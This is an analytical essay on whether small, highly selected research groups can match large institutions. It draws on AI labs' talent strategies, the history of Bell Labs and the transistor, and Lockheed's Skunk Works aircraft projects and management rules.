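# Can a small, highly selected research group match a large institution? Bell Labs, Skunk Works and AI research

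## What would it mean for a small group to match a large institution?

Most research today happens in universities, government laboratories and company research divisions with thousands of staff. An alternative is the small elite group, in which a dozen to a few hundred strictly selected researchers work under one leadership. Its supporters usually cite Skunk Works, the unit in which the aircraft maker Lockheed designed some of its best-known planes, and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, though Bell Labs as a whole employed thousands. The idea has returned in artificial intelligence, where companies now compete to recruit leading researchers and some executives believe that a few dozen or a few hundred people are enough to lead the field.

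In September 2025, soon after Meta rebuilt its AI research around a new unit called TBD Lab, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer that "you need 50 to 100 people" rather than many hundreds, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'*. He explained to the technology newsletter Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, that he wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads. He wanted few layers of management, because he believed people who become managers soon lose their technical skill, and more computing power per researcher than any other lab had.

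He calls the hiring side of this talent density, the share of a group's members who are among the best in their field. A lab that wants high density will turn away people who are merely good, since each of them lowers the share. The benefit may have a limit, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which adding high performers past a certain point made results slightly worse.

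By June 2026 Zuckerberg was giving a smaller number. He suggested on the podcast No Priors that a dozen or a couple dozen elite researchers could make meaningful advances in AI, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). He was there to talk about Biohub, the nonprofit biology institute he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. In the interview transcript, *Biohub* (2026), he explains that its models are smaller than language models because biology offers less data. Two dozen people may well be enough to build a model of proteins but too few to build the next general-purpose chatbot. He also acknowledged that Biohub, like every other lab, probably feels short of computing power.

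The other much-repeated number comes from Naveen Rao, who had built and sold AI start-ups before he took charge of AI at the data company Databricks. An essay on the talent race, Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, quotes him as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models, but gives no source. His answer in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) was looser. The interviewer asked whether he would put the number of researchers who can build a new frontier model under 1,000, and he said "Yeah". Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) reported estimates from a dozen to a thousand. A thousand people would be about 4 percent of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had 9,617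 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, argue the opposite, that building strong institutions is a far better use of money than betting on any individual. They were responding to high pay, including a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to one researcher. They point to LIGO, the global collaboration that first detected gravitational waves; the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts behind many advances in gene editing; and Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins. They write that such institutions amplify what individuals can do and outlast them. These institutions also spread decisions across committees and advisory boards, which Sanders and Schneier count as a benefit in itself,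 since they are writing for universities and care about who science serves as well as how fast it moves.

Sanders and Schneier also cite evidence that papers from larger collaborations had more impact between 1900 and 2011, even after adjusting for self-citation. The most-cited scientists' biggest papers tend to have many authors, and Nobel laureates' teams have grown over time. These findings are strong evidence against the lone genius, but much weaker evidence against Zuckerberg's idea of a group of 50 to 100 people. By Sanders and Schneier's own account, the teams behind the great recent advances ranged from dozens of people to thousands, which includes groups of that size. DeepMind is also a weak example for them, because it competes for the same star researchers as everyone else.

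### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world at the time. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, gives a simplified account of the work in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The lab builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, then applies further techniques to draw out abilities that pretraining left latent.

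In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The lab measures the model's loss, the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the geometric average of the probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then past 45. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, so steps that look small can matter.

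Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and that the pretraining loss does not depend on it.

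There is a lot of other work besides these two stages. Some staff gather and clean data. Engineers write the software that keeps thousands of chips working together on one training run. Others run the finished model for its users, and at that scale one person's code can save a great deal of money. Rao told The Verge that he estimated a programmer from his first company, who now works at OpenAI, had saved OpenAI $4 billion.

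Before any large training run, researchers also test ideas on smaller ones. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, as distinct from the power used to train the final model or serve users. No lab can try everything, so it relies on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and interpreting the results. Zuckerberg's promise of more computing power per researcher than any rival would largely let each researcher with taste run more experiments.

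Frontier progress, the rate at which the most capable models improve, comes from more computation and from algorithmic progress, which gives a more capable model from the same amount of computation. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article, gives his figures, which allow a rough comparison of the two. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3 stood at 0.902. On a capability index that pools many benchmarks, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

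Unlike GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 were reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. This change of method raised the score more than GPT-4.5's extra size did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's numbers the same way and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from improvements made after pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the idea, but it does suggest that a lab with a better method can beat one with a bigger model.

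### Three separate claims

People who say that a few hundred researchers matter most may mean that a few people supply the decisive ideas, that a small group can do the whole job alone, or that progress would slow sharply if those few people left. The first claim can be true without the other two. A handful of people could have every important idea and still need thousands of engineers to turn those ideas into a working model. They could also be quite replaceable, if others were only six months behind.

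It is plausible that a few people supply the decisive ideas, though much of the evidence is testimony. Rao says that one researcher's ideas can now change a whole product, as a new transistor design once could in the chip industry. OpenAI's Pachocki says that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, which suggests that seeing them is a rare skill. Reasoning models are an example of how much one such insight can matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

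None of that is enough for a company to decide whom to hire. Someone would have to trace the main advances back to the people who thought of them and see whether the same names recur. If the names change each time, hiring the people behind the last breakthrough does little to help a lab make the next one. It would also help to know how many rivals were already close to the same advances.

Whether a small group can do the whole job depends on who counts as a member. TBD Lab had about 50 members, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Meta's restructuring placed it alongside separate teams for AI products, infrastructure and longer-term projects. Rao told The Verge that scaling up a model takes a whole layer of software and cloud engineering, and that the engineers who do this are not AI talent "per se". So Zuckerberg's 50 to 100 people hold the design in their heads, but one of the world's richest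 companies supports them.

A proper test of the claim would need a full headcount for each small lab that reached the frontier, including its contractors, its cloud supplier and the rivals whose published methods it borrowed. It would also need to include small labs that tried and failed, because selecting only successes can make almost any way of organising research look good.

A small group might come closer to matching a large one than its headcount suggests, because adding researchers leads to more repeated experiments, waiting and meetings. Economists express this loss as a parallelisation penalty, an exponent λ below 1 on the number of researchers *N*, so that effective effort is *N*^λ. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a thousand researchers supply about 32 units of effort and a hundred supply 10, so the smaller group matches the larger if the quality of its members multiplies its total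 by a little over three. At λ = 0.9, the multiplier has to be about eight. Both calculations assume that the two groups have the same computers, which is seldom true.

The claim that progress would slow if the best people left can be about a company or about the field. For a company, the loss may be severe. The paper on Meta's original LLaMA model had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left by 2025, according to Blaze Media. By that September, Zuckerberg had told Sources that he started a new lab because Meta was not on the trajectory it needed. The departures may have caused some of Meta's difficulty, but a poor choice of strategy would look much the same from outside.

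Most of what Meta lost stayed in the field, however. Several LLaMA researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris, which builds its own models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likens frontier AI to a single, tightly connected ecosystem because researchers move between rivals so often. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists job moves as one way ideas spread, along with gossip and reconstruction from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built their own reasoning models after OpenAI's o1. In 2024, Rao noted how fast Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had caught up with labs that started earlier. He attributed this to a halt in progress, but progress has since accelerated, which weakens his explanation.

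Copying is easier than discovery, though, because the copier already knows that the thing can be done. The Blaze Media essay argues that the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, might not have appeared in 2017 without the particular people who devised it. Even if that is true, someone else might have devised it in 2018. The strength of the claim depends on how long the delay would have been, and the best evidence about that would come from fields that lost leading scientists suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the state of their research.

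## Was Bell Labs a small elite group?

Bell Labs was a very large organisation with some small elite groups inside it. AT&T set it up on 1 January 1925 to do research and development for the Bell System, its nationwide telephone business. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an engineer's personal history of his years there, gives a staff of more than 14,000 in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) gives similar figures and puts the annual budget in the early 1980s at $2 billion, roughly $7 billion in today's money.

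Research was a small part of Bell Labs. Noll puts about 6 percent of the staff in the formal Research Area, which works out to roughly 840 people in 1965 and 1,440 in 1981. Research took about 12 percent of the budget, because some development departments also did research. *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* gives other insiders' estimates that basic researchers made up 7 to 18 percent of the staff. *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (Physics Today, 2001) counts 300 to 400 researchers in the physical sciences in the late 1970s. They come closest to a small elite group, and all but one of the Nobel Prizes on Noll's list are for physics.

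The best-known group was much smaller. Six people invented the transistor, the device that amplifies and switches electrical signals in nearly all modern electronics. They worked among thousands of others, so people cite the Labs as evidence for both small teams and large institutions. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* says the Labs "can be cited in support of virtually any point one cares to make". The important question is how much the six depended on the thousands.

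### Choosing people and problems

Bell's recruiters relied on professors they knew. Hoddeson, in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, traces the habit to 1910, when telephone signals still faded too much to cross the continent. Frank Jewett, later the first president of the Labs, wanted a physicist who could build a better amplifier. He asked Robert Millikan, a friend from graduate school who taught at the University of Chicago, for up to three of his best doctoral students. Millikan recommended Harold Arnold, who improved the vacuum tube amplifier enough for the New York to San Francisco line to open in January 1915. Mervin Kelly, who later ran the Labs, was also a student of Millikan's.

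By the 1930s the two main American training centres for the physics of solids were John Slater's department at MIT and Eugene Wigner's group at Princeton, and Bell hired from both. Kelly met Slater's student William Shockley at MIT and telephoned New York for permission to hire him. He wanted an immediate answer, and Shockley accepted.

Kelly may have been a superb judge of scientists, but it also helped that few others were hiring. Invention & Technology quotes the historian William Manchester, who wrote that in 1937 industry had only four research openings for physicists in the country, and that universities paid people with science doctorates $1,500 to $1,800 a year. Four sounds too low, since Bell alone hired several physicists in those years, but a company with money to spend clearly had many candidates to choose from.

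Selection was less strict outside research. Most development engineers arrived with a bachelor's or master's degree, and from 1948 Bell trained them in a programme that staff called "Kelly College". Noll recalls hundreds of new employees entering it each year. Department heads met once a year to rank all the professional staff in their division, and management moved researchers who were not producing results to other work.

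Kelly became director of research in 1936, executive vice president in 1944 and president in 1951, and retired in 1959. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) describes a man with a fierce temper and a phenomenal memory who listened to advice but did not manage by consensus. One of his vice presidents learned never to oppose him in a heated meeting but to wait until the next morning, when Kelly would usually give some ground. Kelly twice submitted his resignation to AT&T's president because important work was short of money, and both times he got the money. His way of managing was very different from the committees and advisory boards that Sanders and Schneier admire in modern research institutions. He believed that creative ideas come from a single mind, and he spent his career building an organisation of thousands around the people who had them.

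Researchers had freedom within limits. Foster Nix, a physicist in a small group that Kelly set up in the 1930s, remembered being told to do whatever he pleased. John Pierce, who went on to direct research and write the memoir of Kelly, was told when he arrived in 1936 to work on vacuum tubes and was otherwise left alone. He later called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found problems to work on by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes. The essay on Bell's questions calls this arrangement a long leash and a narrow fence. The one firm rule was that researchers could not refuse a request for help from the applied staff.

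Bell Labs limited what some of its researchers could study. In 1932 Karl Jansky, who was looking for sources of static in radio telephone calls, found that some of it came from interstellar space. His discovery founded radio astronomy, but management barred him from pursuing it because it had nothing to do with telephones.

James Fisk, president of the Labs in the 1960s, said that of a thousand scientific problems perhaps a hundred are interesting, but only one or two are truly rewarding for both science and the company. He wanted researchers to find those one or two themselves, which takes research taste, but the choice did not depend only on individuals. About 10 percent of the technical staff were systems engineers, whom Kelly organised as a separate unit in 1948. They followed the research and knew the telephone network in detail, including what it cost to run and which parts wore out.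 They judged which findings were worth developing and took the network's problems back to the researchers.

Solving a dull problem could save a lot of money. Bell's chemists developed a plastic to replace the lead sheathing on telephone cables, and one executive liked to say that it saved more than the whole research budget for the decade in which they worked on it. At times the Labs had about as many systems engineers, whose job was to make connections, as basic researchers. Pierce thought the weakness of this arrangement was that it needed inspired leaders. Without them, research could easily drift away from the company's purpose, and the systems engineers could lose touch with both sides.

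Development followed research and systems engineering and employed most of the staff. Western Electric, AT&T's equipment company, then manufactured the products. Kelly put laboratories for the final stage of development inside Western Electric's factories so that designers worked beside the people who would make their products.

### From Kelly's solid-state group to the factory

The transistor is the best test of how much each of these parts contributed. Bell needed enormous numbers of vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and short-lived. Kelly had run the department that improved them, and he wanted a solid device to replace them. The most likely materials were semiconductors such as silicon and germanium, which conduct electricity well only under certain conditions, but nobody understood these materials well enough to design devices with them.

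Shockley and Nix were central to a study group that started in 1936 and met weekly for more than four years to learn the new quantum theory of solids. Hoddeson names eleven members. Three of them (Shockley, Walter Brattain and Charles Townes) later won Nobel Prizes, and another, Fisk, later became president of Bell Labs.

The next advance came from outside the group. At Bell's radio laboratory in Holmdel, New Jersey, Russell Ohl wanted purer silicon for detecting microwaves and asked company metallurgists for help. In 1940 two of them, Jack Scaff and Henry Theurer, produced an ingot with a boundary between two types of silicon. The ingot generated so much electricity under light that Brattain thought someone might be playing a joke on him. Radar then made semiconductors a wartime priority, and laboratories at Bell, Purdue University and elsewhere learned to make very pure silicon and germanium.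 Pierce later said that without these materials nobody would have "stood a ghost of a chance" of making a transistor.

In January 1945 Bell authorised a mixed solid-state group of physicists, chemists and metallurgists. Shockley led its semiconductor subgroup. He worked with the theorist John Bardeen, the experimental physicists Brattain and Gerald Pearson, the physical chemist Robert Gibney and the circuit expert Hilbert Moore, supported by two technical assistants. Shockley's first design used an electric field to control the current through a sliver of semiconductor. It didn't work, and Bardeen explained that the charges were getting trapped at the surface. The team then built a device that used the surface effect, which Bardeen and Brattain demonstrated in December 1947, almost three years after Bell authorised the group. Bell announced the invention in the summer of 1948, according to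 Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*.

Kelly formed a separate group to turn the first transistor into a product instead of asking its inventors to do it, because he thought scientists who moved into development lost touch with their field. This left Shockley free to continue his research, and by 1949 he had produced the junction transistor, a sturdier design that became the standard.

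The transistor was still hard to make. The first ones used germanium, a rare material that worked poorly at high temperatures. On 17 March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum, a Bell chemist, got a transistor to work in silicon, using a tiny layered sample prepared by his metallurgist colleagues. He wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make". Getting from the first demonstration to an easily manufactured transistor had taken more than seven years, over twice as long as the subgroup had needed to invent the device. By 1960 Western Electric was assembling transistors at its plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania.

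This history supports the claim that a few people supply the decisive ideas, but contradicts the claim that they can do the whole job alone. The six started with materials that others had made, and others had to make their device usable. There is also some reason to think that someone else would soon have invented the device without them. Robert Pohl, in Göttingen, had shown in 1938 that a crystal could amplify a signal, though not in any practical way, and in 1945 Kelly expected fierce competition from the other laboratories that had worked on radar.

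### The Nobel record

Counts of Bell Labs' Nobel Prizes differ. Gertner gives 11. Noll lists 12, but he includes work that people began before joining the Labs or continued after leaving, such as Bardeen's work on the theory of superconductivity at the University of Illinois. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009) counts only work done at the Labs, which gives seven prizes shared by 13 people.

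The dates of the discoveries matter more than the total. Clinton Davisson showed in 1927 that electrons behave as waves. The transistor followed in 1947, and Philip Anderson's work on the electronic structure of disordered materials in 1958. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the radiation left by the Big Bang in 1964. In 1969, Willard Boyle and George Smith invented the charge-coupled device, which made digital imaging possible. In 1982, Horst Störmer, Robert Laughlin and Daniel Tsui discovered the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in thin layers.

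No name recurs in that sequence, though one would expect repeats if a few exceptional people had carried Bell Labs. The Labs kept finding new people, or making good use of them, for more than half a century. Some also took a long time to succeed. When the transistor worked, Bardeen had been at Bell for two years, but Shockley had been there for 11 and Brattain, hired in 1929, for 18.

Prizes are an imperfect measure of a company laboratory's worth. Some of Bell's prizes went to theoretical work that never led directly to a technology. Kelly also pressed for the transistor's inventors to receive the Nobel Prize, and he was a foreign member of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, an advantage few research directors had.

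### A monopoly's money

AT&T held a regulated near-monopoly on American telephone service. A few pennies of every dollar customers spent on long-distance calls paid for research and development, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. The historian Michael Riordan told Marketplace in *Bell Labs, the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022) that Bell Labs was rather like a national laboratory funded by the American people.

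In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, and only about 0.3 percent on research alone. Other companies could not easily copy its certainty that the money would continue. AT&T expected to be running the same network in 20 years, so it could wait decades for results. Bell's engineers first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. But being able to wait did not prevent mistakes, and Bell Labs also spent more than $500 million on the Picturephone, a video telephone that customers did not want.

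AT&T's monopoly led to an antitrust case, which the company settled in 1956 through a consent decree. The decree required it to license its patents without royalties and stay out of the computer business. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations over the next five years to measure how much other inventors built on the patents. Follow-on innovation rose outside telecommunications, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper.

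Some of the gains from Bell Labs' research went to much smaller companies. Texas Instruments relied on Bell's patents. Shockley left Bell in 1955, and former colleagues of his founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Engineers at these two firms invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, in 1958. A comparison that credits start-ups with the integrated circuit but counts the cost of the research behind it against Bell Labs would make small companies look better than they were.

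Start-ups also competed for Bell's people. They could offer shares, while a new employee at Bell Labs signed over the rights to all future inventions for a dollar. Invention & Technology dates the start of Bell's decline to these years, well before the break-up, and argues that the Labs increasingly attracted people who did not want to risk founding a company.

### What the decline shows

A second antitrust case ended the Bell System on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over local telephone service. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. About 3,000 of the Labs' 22,000 employees moved to a new research company that served the regional firms.

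Little seemed to change at first. Noll compared the numbers before and after the break-up for the National Science Foundation and found that funding and staff had held up well. Penzias, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work at the Labs, ran research and kept the old ways for as long as he could. Yet by June 1986 Pierce was writing that the mission of the old laboratories was gone and that nothing had replaced it. AT&T now had to compete for customers, and nobody could say what business it would be in in 20 years' time. In 1990 Penzias reorganised research around nearer-term business needs. Robert Dynes, a leading expert on superconductivity, left for a university and said that good research had once been enough but now had to be relevant to the company's business.

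Bell Labs later lost much of its funding and staff as well. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, and most of Bell Labs with it, as Lucent Technologies. By 2001 the physical sciences group had shrunk from 300–400 people to about 60. Philip Platzman, a theorist who had been there for 41 years, told Physics Today that when he had an idea about fibre optics, there was practically nobody down the hall to discuss it with because Lucent had sold that business. Eventually only four scientists remained in the physics department, according to the essay *The Next Bell Labs*.

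Bell Labs' mission and time horizon changed before its people left. If talent had been the main cause of its success, the Labs should have carried on much as before until its best people left. Funding does not explain the decline either, because spending held up in the years when Pierce was already worried. Noll's recollections complicate this, however. When he returned in the early 1970s from two years in Washington, Pierce had gone and William Baker, the head of research, had been promoted. Noll thought their successors lacked vision, and he felt the decline beginning a decade before the break-up. If he is right, a handful of leaders mattered a great deal, though more as managers than as discoverers.

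Penzias stressed the setting, which he described to Gertner as "a problem-rich environment". The growing telephone network kept supplying difficult problems, and Western Electric could manufacture the solutions. The break-up damaged this arrangement, and Lucent's sales damaged it further. It was also hard to imitate, because few companies designed, made and operated an entire national system.

Bell Labs' success was also partly due to the period. Electronics was young, physicists were cheap to hire in the 1930s, and wartime spending paid for much of the work on materials during the Second World War. In 1930, Bell did not stand out from the laboratories of General Electric, DuPont and RCA. The 1984 break-up cannot fully explain Bell's decline, because other corporate laboratories declined at the same time, including those of IBM and Xerox, companies that no court had broken up. The share of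 basic physics papers with authors in industry fell from about 10 percent in 1988 to less than 3 percent in 2005.

The break-up of Bell may not have been bad for innovation in general. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent afterwards, and that the increase came from companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. Patents are a poor guide to physics that wins Nobel Prizes, so the country could have gained telephone technology and still lost a rare home for slow, fundamental research.

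Bell Labs' decline best supports the view that it succeeded by combining secure funding with a practical mission. Able people were necessary, but many of the same people achieved less of the kind of work they had done before once those two conditions were gone. It is harder to say how much the historical period contributed, because the conditions disappeared across American industry at about the same time.

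### Attempts to build another one

Several people have proposed a new Bell Labs. Steven Chu, who won a Nobel Prize for work there, tried to bring its culture to the US Department of Energy as energy secretary, partly through multidisciplinary "energy innovation hubs" (*Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation?*, Physics Today). In *Let's re-create Bell Labs*, also in Physics Today, the physicist Mark Raizen proposed a foundation that would choose exceptionally creative professors as fellows for six years and bring them to a shared laboratory for eight weeks a year. Suson (2019), in *Let's expand the vision of a new Bell Labs!*, objected that fellows would depend on equipment at their home universities, which would shut out scientists at smaller institutions. Raizen's plan copies Bell's selection of people but has no telephone network or Western Electric. Hackaday's *What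 Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?*, which summarises an essay by Brian Potter, concludes that a true copy is unlikely because the original was partly a product of its circumstances.

*Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) comes closer to the original Bell Labs. It proposes about ten laboratories inside existing companies, which would supply real problems and up-to-date technology. Each laboratory would have about $120 million a year, with $20 million from the host company and the rest from a government agency or charity. The total of $1.2 billion a year is more than Bell Labs probably spent on research in the early 1980s. Its whole budget then was worth about $7 billion in today's money, so if research took its usual 12 percent, it cost about $840 million. Tsao's plan leaves the much larger cost of development to the host companies.

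The funders would review all the laboratories after about ten years and renew only the best seven or eight. That would keep weak laboratories from being funded on reputation alone, but it would also take away some of the security that Bell's researchers had. Kelly took over research and hired Shockley in 1936, so a review ten years later would have come a year before the transistor was invented.

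## How did Lockheed's Skunk Works build aircraft with so few people?

Unlike Bell Labs, which could wait decades for a result, Lockheed's secret design unit in Burbank, California, promised its customers a flying aircraft within months. Skunk Works put dozens of people on the job instead of thousands. Its founder, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, ran it by a short list of management rules that he regarded as common sense. The rules saved a great deal of work, but the teams also stayed small because other organisations made the engines and cameras, lent staff and paid without asking for much paperwork.

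### The XP-80 and the U-2

In June 1943 the US Army asked Lockheed for a jet fighter to counter Germany's. Johnson picked a team of engineers and mechanics, who designed and built the prototype, the XP-80, with a British engine in 143 days. That was seven fewer than the Army allowed, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*. Lockheed's wartime plant had no spare room, so the team worked in a rented circus tent. They did most of the job under an informal agreement, because the formal contract didn't arrive until 16 October, four months after work began. Lockheed gives no cost or headcount, but the engineers were few enough for all of them to sign one poster.

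The U-2 spy plane is much better documented, because Lockheed built it for the CIA, whose historians later had full access to the agency's records. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, trace it to a design the Air Force had turned down. Johnson wanted to build an unarmed plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. A panel of scientists led by Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, took the idea to President Eisenhower, who approved it in November 1954.

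On 26 November Johnson called five trusted engineers into his office and told them to start the following Monday, according to Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic*. Within a week he had pulled 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects, though he couldn't tell their supervisors why. Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works* adds that Art Viereck, a shop man Johnson trusted, ran production. The team grew to 81 people, according to a less censored copy of the CIA history, and their working week rose from 45 hours to 65. That is as many hours as about 130 people work on a 40-hour week, so the headcount understates the effort.

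Johnson promised a first flight by 2 August 1955, eight months after the start, and the U-2 flew that summer. The prototype of Bell's rival design, the X-16, was not due until the following spring. The CIA had budgeted $22.5 million for 20 airframes. Lockheed's final price was $18,977,597, about 16 percent under budget and less than $1 million per aircraft. It included a profit of just under $2 million.

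The price left out some of the most difficult components. The Air Force supplied the engines, diverting them from those Pratt & Whitney was building for Air Force bombers and fighters. The CIA separately bought the cameras from Hycon, which brought in the optics firm Perkin-Elmer and the Harvard lens designer James Baker. To pick out small targets from twice the usual height, the cameras had to be almost four times as good as existing ones. Baker designed new lenses with the help of a computer at Boston University and ground their most difficult surfaces himself.

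Lockheed also saved money by reusing tools. The CIA history says that only the U-2's wings and tail were unique and that Lockheed made the rest with the jigs and dies of its F-104 fighter. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, doubts this, saying that a change of engine had altered the shape of the rear fuselage (comments reproduced in Richelson 2013, *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*).

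Johnson kept the U-2 light by designing it for a single purpose. He built it to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, the limit for a transport plane, and attached the tail with three bolts. Air Force engineers preferred the X-16 because it had two engines and an armoured cockpit and could fly other kinds of missions. Pilots needed great skill to fly the U-2, and three fatal crashes followed in 1956. Lockheed could build it quickly and cheaply partly because it left out what a more general aircraft would have needed.

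### The A-12

The next project, a successor to the U-2 that Soviet radar could not track, was much harder. Lockheed and its rival Convair began working on designs for the CIA in early 1958, without government contracts or funds. Johnson's designs ran from the A-1 to the A-12. His crew numbered only 50 in the spring of 1959, when it began to build a full-scale model for radar tests.

That August Lockheed offered 12 aircraft, without engines, for $96.6 million, against $121.6 million from Convair. Some of the CIA's representatives preferred Convair's design, which would have been harder to see on radar. Skunk Works won largely because of its record. It had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget, while the Air Force members of the selection panel feared that Convair would repeat the delays and overruns of its B-58 bomber.

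Lockheed did not repeat that record with the A-12, which was late and over budget. The first aircraft was due on 1 August 1961 but did not fly until April 1962, and then with substitute engines because Pratt & Whitney's J58 was not ready. An A-12 first flew with two J58s in January 1963, and Lockheed finished the final tests in November 1965. By October 1961 the cost had reached $136 million and was still climbing, so the CIA cut its order to 10 aircraft for $161.2 million. The price of each aircraft had doubled, from about $8 million to $16 million.

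The A-12 had to fly at Mach 3.2, which would heat parts of its skin to almost 900°F. It needed fuel, lubricants and hydraulic fluids that did not exist. Johnson chose a titanium alloy for the airframe because aluminium could not stand the heat and steel was too heavy. Lockheed rejected up to 80 percent of the early deliveries from its supplier, Titanium Metals Corporation, and the metal was so hard that ordinary tools broke on it. Corning Glass Works needed three years and $2 million to make a camera window that could stand the heat without distorting the picture. Cost overruns on the J58 engine threatened the whole project until the Navy contributed $38 million, hoping to use the engine itself, though it never did.

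Some of the main ideas also came from outside Lockheed. Edward Purcell, a physicist on Land's committee, and Franklin Rodgers, a radar specialist at another institute, suggested that a continuously curving body would reflect less radar. Johnson added curved edges along the fuselage, which gave the aircraft its cobra-like shape, and wind tunnel tests showed that the edges also produced useful lift.

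In January 1960, after a last round of weight cuts, Johnson wrote in his project log that no performance margin remained and that the job was now "12 times as hard" as anything his team had done. Skunk Works kept its promises when it could assemble an aircraft largely from things that already existed, but it ran late and over budget, as Convair had, when it had to wait for new materials and a new engine.

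### Johnson's 14 rules

Johnson eventually wrote down his method as 14 rules, which Lockheed says the unit still follows. Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works* reproduces them. Most of the rules remove a particular kind of waiting, explaining or checking.

The first rule, which Buteau also notes in *Lessons from Kelly Johnson*, gives the project manager almost complete control and has him report to a division president or someone higher. Decisions then spend less time moving up and down a hierarchy. This worked best when the customer's manager had similar authority. Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project for the CIA, could commit up to $100,000 himself and needed only the director's approval for more. In January 1960 he learned that changes to hide the A-12 from radar had reduced the altitude it could reach. Johnson offered to take 1,000 pounds off the aircraft and add 2,000 pounds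 of fuel, and Bissell authorised construction within days.

Another rule restricts the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual number. This can reduce communication by a larger proportion than it reduces headcount, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, or 300 pairs for 25 people and 31,125 for 250. Organisations reduce the number of pairs who need to talk by dividing people into departments, but then somebody has to carry information between the departments.

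Johnson wanted the customer's project office to be small too, because every official who follows a project can ask questions that an engineer must stop to answer. The U-2 project headquarters had 25 people, 18 from the CIA and seven from the Air Force. Pocock remarks that the number today would be 125. Johnson's rules also kept reports to a minimum, but he wanted a thorough record of important work and a monthly review of costs.

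Johnson also simplified the process for changing drawings. In many factories, an engineer who changes a part must issue a new drawing and wait for others to approve it. Johnson put his engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics hit a problem, they gathered around the drafting table, and the engineer pencilled the change onto the drawing. This let the team fix most faults in hours instead of days or weeks.

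Another rule has the designers test their own aircraft in flight, so they learn about faults firsthand rather than from another department's report. On 25 April 1962 a Lockheed test pilot flew the first A-12 less than two miles at a height of about 20 feet, and had trouble because several controls were connected wrongly. Lockheed's staff fixed them, and he flew for 40 minutes the next day. The aircraft lost some panels along the edges of its body on that flight, and the team found them and glued them back on in four days.

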